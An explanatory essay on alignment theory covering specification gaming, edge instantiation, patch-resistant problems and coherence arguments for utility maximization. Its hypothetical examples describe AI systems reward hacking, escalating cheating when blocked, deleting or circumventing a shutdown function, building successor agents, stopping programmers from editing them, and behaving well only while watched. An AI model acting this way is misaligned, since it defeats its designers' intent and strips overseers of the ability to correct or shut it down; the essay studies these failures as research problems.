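# When a failure argument should rule out an AI design and when it should set a research agenda

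## Two conclusions that can be drawn from a failure argument

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of its theory consists of failure arguments, which are arguments that AI systems of a certain kind will behave badly under stated conditions. The best known goes roughly like this. Nobody can write down everything people care about. A very capable system with a written goal will look for whatever scores highest by that goal, and the highest-scoring option may well harm something the writers left out. So a sufficiently capable system of this kind is likely to do something terrible.

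People who accept every step of this argument still disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that researchers should give up on such systems as a route to safe AI and look for a different kind. Others treat the argument as a description of an unsolved problem and try to solve it. The same disagreement has arisen over systems that search for highly rated plans, systems meant to accept being switched off, and today's language models.

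### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is the standard by which a system, or the process that trains it, ranks options. A utility function is an objective that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. A system can seldom predict with certainty what its actions will lead to, so it has to use expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

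A delivery robot's utility function might assign 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that gets lost. On the highway, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 and gets lost with probability 0.2, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. On the back road, parcels never get lost but arrive late half the time, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore takes the highway. But if lost parcels make customers furious, the designers might have assigned −10 to a loss had they thought about it. The highway's expected utility would then be only 6, so the robot should have taken the back road, even though it calculated correctly from the utilities it was given.

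The robot's table is a proxy, meaning the objective a system actually has, which only approximates what its designers want. This mismatch is called goal misspecification.

Most of today's AI systems have no such table. Developers train them, often by reinforcement learning. The system tries things and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more common. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. The reward is a proxy too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block upside down. For current models, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*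 (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to track once people or machines start optimizing it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a worked example in which a text generator has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time.

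| | How often | True acceptability | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a score for something irrelevant. Anyone who checked the reward against ordinary output would mostly see the first two answers, which it ranks correctly. Training the generator to give the answer with the highest reward raises average reward from about 0.55 to 0.64 but lowers average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4, because the highest-reward answer is the rare one, which is the least acceptable.

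### The form of the argument

A failure argument claims that systems with feature F, under conditions C, will show failure X. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes an unusually clear argument of this form. F is the pursuit of a fixed consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about. (Training a system to copy human actions uses a different sort of objective, which scores the actions themselves.) C is that the system is extremely capable, the environment is complex, and the designers can convey only a limited amount of information about what they want. X is catastrophe, defined as a result worse than what an untrained network would have produced by acting more or less at random. The danger in this argument comes from competence, since an incompetent system with the same bad objective does little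 harm.

Readers tend to skip the conditions of a failure argument, though much depends on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete goal specification is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The delivery robot with the wrong number for lost parcels is harmless in a town that has only back roads. Similarly, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the developers would. By that standard, a number can be wrong without doing damage as long as the ranking stays the same.

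A failure in practice is also weaker evidence for a failure argument than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the cause may be the objective, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or some interaction of these. If the robot loses parcels because its map is out of date, the failure is not evidence about utility functions.

### Dropping the feature or preventing the failure

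If a failure argument is sound, F and C together cause X. Anyone who wants to avoid X must therefore give up F or break C.

Ruling out means giving up F. Someone who rules out a design family, meaning all designs that share the feature, concludes that people should neither build them nor keep studying them as a route to safe AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, came close to this in his 2019 post *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. Because there were so many negative results about goal-directed systems, he thought the natural next step was to look for other designs that would be about as useful economically. A milder and more recent case is Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They prove results about how an agent can pass a demanding alignment check and still ruin what people value once it optimizes hard enough. They take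 this as a reason to build systems that optimize less hard, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one. They warn against relying only on training before deployment, but they don't dismiss it.

A repair agenda keeps F and looks for the missing part that would prevent X. Krakovna and colleagues read the Lego case this way. They attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as it should, so the remaining task is to design better rewards. This reading has long been the default. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers typically describe alignment failures as a mismatch between the system's utility function and the intended one, and the remedy is then to match the two more closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*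 (2026), an international research agenda, also includes specification among its topics and describes it as defining the system's purpose.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a better learning algorithm finds loopholes a worse one would miss, so repair requires designers to get better at specifying tasks as systems become more capable. A reward that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for this year's. Someone inclined to rule the family out will see a race that the designers are bound to lose at some point, while someone inclined to repair it will see ordinary engineering, in which requirements get stricter as machines get stronger. The failure argument alone doesn't settle this disagreement, because it leaves open how fast specification can improve.

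A third response is to delay or forbid building. Unlike ruling out a design, this is aimed at everyone who might build it, since a company can still build a design family that a researcher has dropped. In the discussion under his post, Shah admitted that people might go ahead with goal-directed systems because they underestimate the danger or are racing each other, and he hoped that the people who matter could be persuaded of the risk. Those who don't share that hope have a reason to want rules. Delay is compatible with either of the other conclusions, since both a new design and a repair take time. It becomes the main recommendation for people who think that every family capable enough to be useful is subject to some failure argument, and that nobody is close to a repair.

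### Where a design family begins and ends

Whether a proposal drops a feature or repairs a system can depend on how one words F. Marklund and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the catastrophe they describe. One is to limit capability, for instance by keeping the trained model close to the model that training started from. This keeps F but breaks C. The other is to keep revising the objective while the system works, using feedback from the designer and letting the system ask when it is unsure. This is a repair if F is "maximizes an objective about outcomes," but a new design if F is "maximizes a *fixed* objective about outcomes," which is how they word it, because the revising system then no longer has F. Quantilizers have also been described both ways. Cross and colleagues present them as an alternative to utility maximizers, while Marklund and colleagues cite the same proposal among the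 ways to limit a system that has a bad objective.

This changes what the original argument covers, though not what the engineers would build. If a system is outside F, the argument gives no reason to expect either failure or success, so somebody has to check whether a similar argument applies to it.

The phrase "utility maximizer" has caused much more confusion, because in one sense everything is a utility maximizer. Shah gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), though others had found it before him. For any policy, there is a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action *a* after the history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy perfectly maximizes U. For example, a toy car that turns left at every corner maximizes a function that gives 1 point for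 each left turn. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that only twitches.

If the toy car is a utility maximizer, then an argument that utility maximizers are dangerous is either false or about something else. The usual argument depends on the system having a goal that guides its choices, even in situations its designers never thought of. The car's utility function doesn't guide its choices, because someone derived it from the car's behavior after the fact. If there is a wall on the left, the car bumps into it and doesn't try to remove it to increase its utility. It also makes little sense to ask what would happen if the designers had got the car's utility function slightly wrong, since they never gave it one.

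So the phrase has to refer to what goes on inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, an explicit utility maximizer is a system that scores outcomes with a stored function and picks the action with the highest expected score. The delivery robot is one, while the toy car can only be described as if it were. With this definition, "do not build utility maximizers" excludes some systems and permits others, as a useful instruction must.

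It is hard to establish whether the strict definition covers the systems people most want to know about. Nobody wrote a stored utility function into a language model, but training could still produce a network that runs its own search toward an objective no programmer chose. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood. They were also unsure whether a system needs internal search to push consistently toward an unsafe end. Developers commonly train a system and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, and such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective about outcomes while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work whether it might behave as though it were. An argument about explicit maximizers therefore applies to a trained network only with a further premise, such as a finding about the network's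 internals or a coherence argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be exploited.

### What hangs on the choice

The two conclusions lead people to work on different things. Shah writes in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that he entered the field thinking the task was to find the right utility function, and he worked on inferring people's values from behavior that contains unknown biases. He later became pessimistic about this work. He had also heard many good ideas that didn't fit a system optimizing for a goal, and these eventually led him to give up the assumption that a superintelligent system must maximize something over the long term. He recommends exploring other designs, such as systems that follow human norms, or that do bounded tasks and stop. Someone who read the same failure arguments as a repair agenda would have kept the goal-optimizing design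 and worked on better objectives, better training, or limits on how hard a system optimizes.

Either conclusion can be a serious mistake. Ruling out a family of designs that could have been repaired throws away what people already know about it. One commenter on Shah's post objected that goal-directed agents have an existing body of theory, which might one day allow rigorous reasoning about their safety, whereas the theory of the alternatives would start from scratch. If the family can't be repaired, continuing to work on it means spending years on fixes that fail once systems get stronger. Researchers may have trouble telling which situation they are in. Rogero reported in September 2026 that the field had no remedy for reward hacking (scoring well on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose) that would hold up as capabilities grow quickly, but that it had partial remedies, such as tests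 that are harder to cheat on. Researchers could see this kind of partial progress whether or not the problem can eventually be solved.

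## Edge instantiation and the failure of patches

Many partial remedies are patches, which are rules or penalties that designers add to block a bad behavior after somebody notices it. In *Edge instantiation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that most simple patches move the problem somewhere else. His example is a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron, as in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The designers patch it three times, and it can still go wrong after each patch.

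### Filling a cauldron

The designers want about four buckets of water in the cauldron, but they start with a utility function that rises with the amount of water touching the cauldron's inside. Under this function, 4,000 buckets are better than four, so the robot floods the workplace.

The designers respond by forbidding the robot to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four ten-liter buckets weigh about 40 kilograms, so the rule still allows the intended plan. But the robot uses its allowance to build small helper robots, which build more helpers. The rule doesn't cover what the helpers move, and the room floods again.

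The designers might then stop rewarding extra water and switch to a function that gives 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is now the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and the robot is never quite certain of success. If carrying four buckets and stopping gives 0.999, while building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron gives 0.9999, the robot builds the helpers, because the function has no penalty to outweigh even a tiny gain.

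Suppose the designers had deducted 0.001 for a flood. The flooding plan would then score 0.9989 and lose. This works until the robot finds another way to gain 0.0009 with no listed penalty, such as locking everyone out of the workshop so that nobody can tip the cauldron over. In a Stanford talk that MIRI published as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky points out that people's own utility function would also include floods, deaths and an endless list of other things. The robot's function matches it only as long as the robot has few options.

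The last patch has the robot accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999 without looking for a better one. Four buckets and the flood both meet this threshold, so any part of the system that optimizes something could influence which one the robot chooses. Yudkowsky imagines a plan-suggesting subroutine that proposes the flood to save disk space. The robot could also meet the threshold by building a second robot that maximizes expected utility.

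The objection to the threshold robot is weaker than the other steps in the argument. A maximizing robot floods the room because flooding scores highest, while the threshold robot floods it only if something else in its design leads it to. A designer would answer the objection by showing that nothing in the design does so, and quantilizers are one attempt at this.

### Smiling faces

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that no longer resembles what the designers meant. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that a system maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

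The standard example comes from a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. If it has an amount of matter M and each face takes an amount m, it can make M/m faces. The goal doesn't specify how large a face should be, so the machine can make the most faces by making each one as small as possible while it still counts as a smile.

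In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

In an email that June, Yudkowsky answered that a system doesn't inspect its own code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. His essay *Magical Categories* distinguishes between telling two things apart and deciding which of them counts as a smile. Suppose the training pictures show three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. "Human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" both sort these pictures perfectly. The two rules would give different results only for something like a molecular smiley face, and the training data contains none because the system couldn't make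 them at that stage.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligent system would know the difference, but under his proposal the system's values come from the recognizer, so the knowledge helps only if something makes the system act on it. In 2004 he had revised the plan so that the recognizer would keep learning, guided by the agreement of the humans it currently recognized. Yudkowsky thought the system would then make a great many objects resembling programmers who say yes. Smiling is also only a proxy for happiness, so even a perfect recognizer of human smiles, he added, would leave the system free to wire real faces into a permanent smile.

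### Banning plans one at a time

The cap on moved material failed because of what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid a bad plan, the best remaining plan is often very similar. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the technical explanation site Arbital, tells a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Once it is capable enough to think of giving people heroin, it plans to do that, and the programmers deduct 100 points for heroin. It switches to cocaine, then to a new drug on nobody's list, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin.

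A hypothetical example shows why the bans achieve so little. Suppose the intended plan, helping around the house, scores 60. Heroin scores 100, cocaine 99.8, and the new drug 99.7, with other bad plans at every 0.1 from 99.6 down to 60.1. The penalty lowers heroin's score to 0, so the system picks cocaine. If cocaine and the new drug are banned too, the top plan still scores 99.6. There are 399 bad plans that score above the intended one, so the system still picks a bad plan after 398 bans.

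The bans would seem to work at first. While the only plans the system can find are heroin and housework, banning heroin sends it back to housework. After the next upgrade, it finds cocaine. In Arbital's story, the AI eventually becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and then it finds another plan, which they can no longer ban. A ban also leaves the scores of all other plans unchanged. A real repair would have to lower the scores of all the bad plans at once, including those nobody has thought of.

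In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that damaged warships in a naval wargame could trade places with ships held in the rear, so the organizers made the swap slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One new rule favored ships that sank themselves when damaged, so that they wouldn't slow the fleet. Rogero reports a similar pattern in current AI agents, which often escalate when developers block one way of cheating.

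Arbital gives three conditions for the problem: the system searches for plans that meet some criterion, the space of plans is too rich for anyone to survey, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against playing in the center works because anyone can check all nine squares and see no other square has the same effect. Chess is too large to survey, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep adding patches to say what good play is. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every system with a stored objective.

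### What "patch-resistant" means

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a general class of patch-resistant problems, for which most simple solutions fail and cause the problem to reappear somewhere else. Both this article and *Edge instantiation* say that this doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable.

The article traces most alleged cases to one of two sources. One is instrumental pressure, which arises because some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Suppose the programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. They deduct a million points for deleting it, so the AI writes a second function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalize that too, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off. Each penalty discourages one method but leaves the AI with the same reason to keep its work going.

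The other source is the complexity of what people value. An AI whose goal is more smiles proposes putting metal pins in people's lips. The programmers redefine the goal as the brain states that normally produce smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates. They explain that happiness should come from real events, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. Each new definition is closer to what the programmers mean but still much simpler, so the outcome that maximizes it is still not the one they want.

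### The burglar alarm

Arbital compares all this to an episode in the history of AI. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. Researchers once tried to express this in logical rules:

- If the alarm goes off, there is a burglar.
- If there is an earthquake, the alarm goes off.
- If the alarm goes off and there is an earthquake, there is no burglar.

In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. Suppose a program has rules that infer an alarm from an earthquake, a burglar from an alarm, and no burglar from an alarm during an earthquake. If it learns of an earthquake, it will conclude both that there is a burglar and that there isn't. Researchers devised nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. According to Arbital, these led to endless special cases.

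A causal model handles the example without needing a special rule for each exception. It records that burglars and earthquakes each cause alarms, and how likely each is. Suppose that on a given night the probability of a burglar is 0.01 and that of an earthquake is 0.001, independently, and that the alarm goes off exactly when at least one of them occurs. The probability of an alarm is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099. Given an alarm, the probability of a burglar is 0.01 / 0.01099, or about 0.91. Once the program learns that there was an earthquake, the earthquake explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglar falls back to 0.01. Adding a third cause of alarms would take only one more arrow and one more probability.

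People had spent years on exceptions when they needed a different representation. That is a good reason to stop adding exceptions, but it leaves open how much of the rest of the design to rule out. Causal models kept a good deal of the older design, since they are still explicit descriptions of the world from which a program calculates its conclusions. Someone who had decided from the burglar alarm that explicit descriptions were hopeless would have missed them. Programmers also still use nonmonotonic logics in tools such as answer set programming.

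It is also easier to interpret in hindsight, because no one could tell from the growing pile of special cases whether a compact replacement existed. A commenter on the Arbital article says that in hard theoretical work every approach tends to have at least one step that doesn't work, and that researchers usually can't get past that step until they understand it. If so, people should expect repeated failure even when a solution exists.

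The Arbital article gives a reason to think that values are a harder case than alarms. Reasoning about causes seems to have a common core, so a program with that core can handle new examples. The article argues that human values have many independent parts, and that getting happiness right does not help a program get freedom right. There may therefore be no short formula for them. The article concludes that alignment researchers should look for safety properties that have a simple core and that together make a powerful system safe without endless patching.

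### The original repair agenda

Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a research problem and names three possible solutions, while leaving room for others. Designers could aim for full coverage, a utility function that includes everything people care about, so that the system has nothing valuable left to push to an extreme. They could aim for limited optimization, in which no stage of the system's thinking drives toward extremes. The instructions would still be ambiguous, but the system would no longer tend toward the worst readings of them. Or they could build a low-impact system, which prefers plans that change little besides what it was asked to change.

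The transcript of MIRI's Stanford talk shows how work on low impact went. The first attempt subtracts a penalty for impact from the cauldron robot's score. If the penalty counts how many things an action disturbs, it stops working once the robot learns about gravity, because every movement then disturbs everything slightly and gets the same penalty. The next attempt compares the world after action *a* with the world after doing nothing, ∅, and adds up the differences over all variables: Σ|xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)|. A system that cures cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patients still die, to keep the death statistics the same. And because a small disturbance completely changes next year's weather, the air molecules will end up elsewhere whatever the system does, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from rearranging the atmosphere.

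Yudkowsky told his audience that this was an open problem and invited them to work on it. Each of the attempts changed the score of every plan, rather than just banning a single plan. They still failed in ways that resemble the failures they were meant to prevent, which is some evidence that the difficulty isn't just due to lazy patching.

Others read the same argument as a reason to drop the design. In the comments under Arbital's article on unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of the argument but took it as a "reductio against particular approaches," such as building an AI with an explicit and directly defined goal. He wrote that if people can't define what they want to maximize, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize something explicitly defined. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's own alternative, approval agents (which choose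 actions by whether an overseer would approve), would turn out to maximize over a rich space of options once somebody worked out the details. They agreed about the cauldron robot but disagreed about whether the replacement would have the same problem.

### Testing the premises

*Edge instantiation* names two premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so getting smarter doesn't by itself make a system care what its designers meant. This is hard to dispute for a goal that somebody wrote down. A robot that gets better at predicting water levels has no reason to start caring about the carpet. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals a particular kind of training will produce.

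The other premise is that human values are complex. If a short formula captured them, designers could write it down, and the highest-scoring plan would be what people wanted. The examples make this premise plausible, but it matters less when a system learns its objective. Image classifiers recognize cats even though nobody can write down what a cat looks like. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that the process by which human values form is not that complex and works on principles close to those of deep learning, the method behind current AI. If that is right, developers might reproduce the process without having to describe the values it produces.

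Today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and they can explain why nobody wants a galaxy filled with smiley faces. The distinction in *Magical Categories* still applies to them, because a system can have a concept without acting on it. So for a trained system, the complexity of values matters less than whether training makes the system act on the concepts it has learned.

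### Learning from patches

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested treating patches as examples for an AI to learn from. In his illustration, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners add the rule "don't break any white vases." Then it breaks a blue vase, so they add a rule about blue vases, and later one about red vases. Armstrong would have the robot work out what these rules are meant to prevent and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Some learning of this kind is necessary anyway, because even the first rule has to cover white vases in every room and light. The hope is that a robot with enough varied patches could infer restrictions that nobody gave it, such as one against imprisoning small children.

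In the happiness example, this would lower the scores of many bad plans together, as a repair has to. Armstrong leaves open whether enough patches exist to teach the rest, and whether a system could learn from them rather than learn to manipulate the people who write them. The simplest rule that fits the data may be the wrong one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example. Arbital gives a different reason for pessimism: examples that people label by hand are unlikely to cover every way a plan can be bad. How widely a system generalizes from corrections is an empirical question, and the cauldron example can't settle it because the cauldron robot doesn't learn its goal.

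### Systems that nobody wrote

By 2025 Yudkowsky had turned to systems that developers train. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). The argument now defines the design family by how people make the system. Instead of a list of repairs, it now leads to the conclusion that nobody should build such a system with current methods and understanding.

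The book's online resources discuss limited optimization as laziness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers who spend heavily to penalize a model in training whenever it does more than a task requires. They predict "something like a surface patch," which wouldn't hold once the model was capable enough to cure cancer and could change itself. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they argue that a lazy AI may, like the threshold robot, find it just as easy to build a hard-working AI and leave the job to that. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they argue that passivity conflicts with usefulness.

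The claim about laziness is harder to check than the cauldron example because it predicts what training will find, whereas anyone can see that 0.9999 is more than 0.999. It rests on the lesson they draw from past research, and they describe their analogies as simplifications of a reason that is hard to convey. As an example of a crude patch, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* reports that xAI eventually had to order its chatbot Grok not to look up what Elon Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. But that was an instruction to a finished model, so it doesn't show what better training could do.

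The blogger Nicholas Decker defends patching. He writes that there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and go on to the next problem. They also test ahead of time and build in redundancy. Scott Alexander's *nicholas decker in hell* (2026) answers with a fable in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him for every mistake and every attempt to escape. After some months without trouble, they conclude that he is obedient and plan to make a million stronger copies of him. But the beatings have taught him only to behave while the demons can still beat him. An airplane, unlike Decker, can't act differently because somebody is testing it. Alexander places AI systems somewhere between airplanes and humans in this respect, and allows that training may sometimes instill values that last.

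There is evidence that training can do more than the story of the bans suggests. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike reports that new training data brought one measured kind of misbehavior in models working as agents down to essentially zero, where it has stayed in later models. Leike nevertheless calls this alignment "on easy mode," because people can still read and understand what the models produce. The heroin story also has a quiet period after every ban. A low rate of a behavior that developers trained against is therefore weaker evidence than a drop in bad behaviors they didn't train against, and Armstrong's proposal would need the latter.

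## Whether a capable AI must maximize a utility function

A failure argument about utility maximizers gives people a reason to stop building them only if some other design could do the same work. One argument in alignment theory implies that no other design could. According to this argument, a trader can use a series of trades to get an agent whose choices fit no utility function to give up something it values for nothing, and a very capable agent wouldn't fall for this. If so, every very capable agent is a utility maximizer, and the only options are to repair the objective or to avoid building agents that capable. But if people merely tend to build maximizers because they are useful, they could build something else.

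### The four axioms

The reasoning starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
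- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing both with the same third lottery Z, in the same proportions, doesn't change the preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. A small enough risk of Z is worth taking for the sake of X, and a large enough one isn't.

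An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. An observer could work out the utilities from the agent's choices. The delivery robot described earlier gave 10 to a parcel on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. It is therefore indifferent between a parcel that is certain to be late and one with a 40% chance of arriving on time and a 60% chance of being lost, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. An observer who sets the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0 can find the 4 by varying these chances until the robot is indifferent.

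The theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are meant to supply one.

### A money pump

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a job applicant. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The applicant prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for dropping one rank. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 does make up for dropping two. The applicant starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. They end up with their original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

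An applicant who saw the third swap coming could stop after the first and keep C. So Gustafsson gives a version that works on people with foresight. Suppose the dean announces all his offers in advance. First, the applicant may pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If they refuse, he will offer to swap B for A, and if they refuse that too, he will offer to swap C for A. The applicant reasons backward. At the last offer they would take C over A. They would therefore accept B at the second offer, because they prefer B to C. So refusing to pay at the start would get them B, and they prefer A to B by more than $20. They pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

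### From preferences to machines

Coherence arguments extend this to AI. Their first premise is that any agent whose choices can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Their second premise is that sufficiently advanced systems won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as expected utility maximizers.

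Shah objects in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments apply only once an agent has preferences, and that they don't show it must have any. A programmer can write a system that selects actions without rating their consequences. No one can pump money out of it in the relevant sense, because it has no preference for keeping anything. One commenter suggested a program that tries to prove or disprove statements from a database of facts. Shah agreed, but added that if someone asks such a program which action would maximize some function and then acts on the answer, the combined system is goal-directed.

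Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which finds that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite establishes the first step. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money however things turn out, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

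A commenter replied with a small theorem of the missing kind. If an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall, then its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls far short of establishing expected utility. The commenter also acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier authors had made a mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

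### Options an agent can't rank

Much therefore depends on whether the agent's preferences are complete. They are incomplete if the agent has a preferential gap between two options, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But in Thornley's example, someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn after a dollar is added to the egg.

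This person can lose money too. Suppose they start with the egg and a dollar. They don't prefer that to the album, so they might swap. They also don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so they might swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Unlike the applicant, they have no preference for making either swap. Thornley proposes that they avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, because they had already given up the egg and the dollar.

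Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason backward. The agent could get stuck only if every remaining option were worse than something it had turned down, but an agent that knew its future offers would have foreseen this and taken the better option when it was available. Suppose the policy requires the agent to take C instead of B because B is worse than A, which it rejected earlier. C can't be worse than B, because C would then also be worse than A, and the policy would rule it out too.

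Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and he holds that a rational agent considers only the options it still has. By the second swap, the dollar is a sunk cost, so taking the egg is not irrational. He thinks the mistake is the first swap. But he is asking whether preferences could lead to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely, and he isn't trying to show that they have bad effects in practice. For predicting what AI systems will do, it is enough that a system following Thornley's policy keeps its dollar.

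Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. Thornley's example gives this some support. Once the agent has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as if the album were at least as good as both, and therefore better than the egg alone. The more choices it makes, the more its behavior may look like that of an agent with a complete ranking.

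### How much exploitation would matter

Bales's own objections start with continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The closest argument involves an agent that won't accept even a tiny risk of some outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk, or an even smaller one. That may be unwise, but each payment removes a risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose.

He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Such a board could be money-pumped just as the applicant was, yet companies still vote this way, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages.

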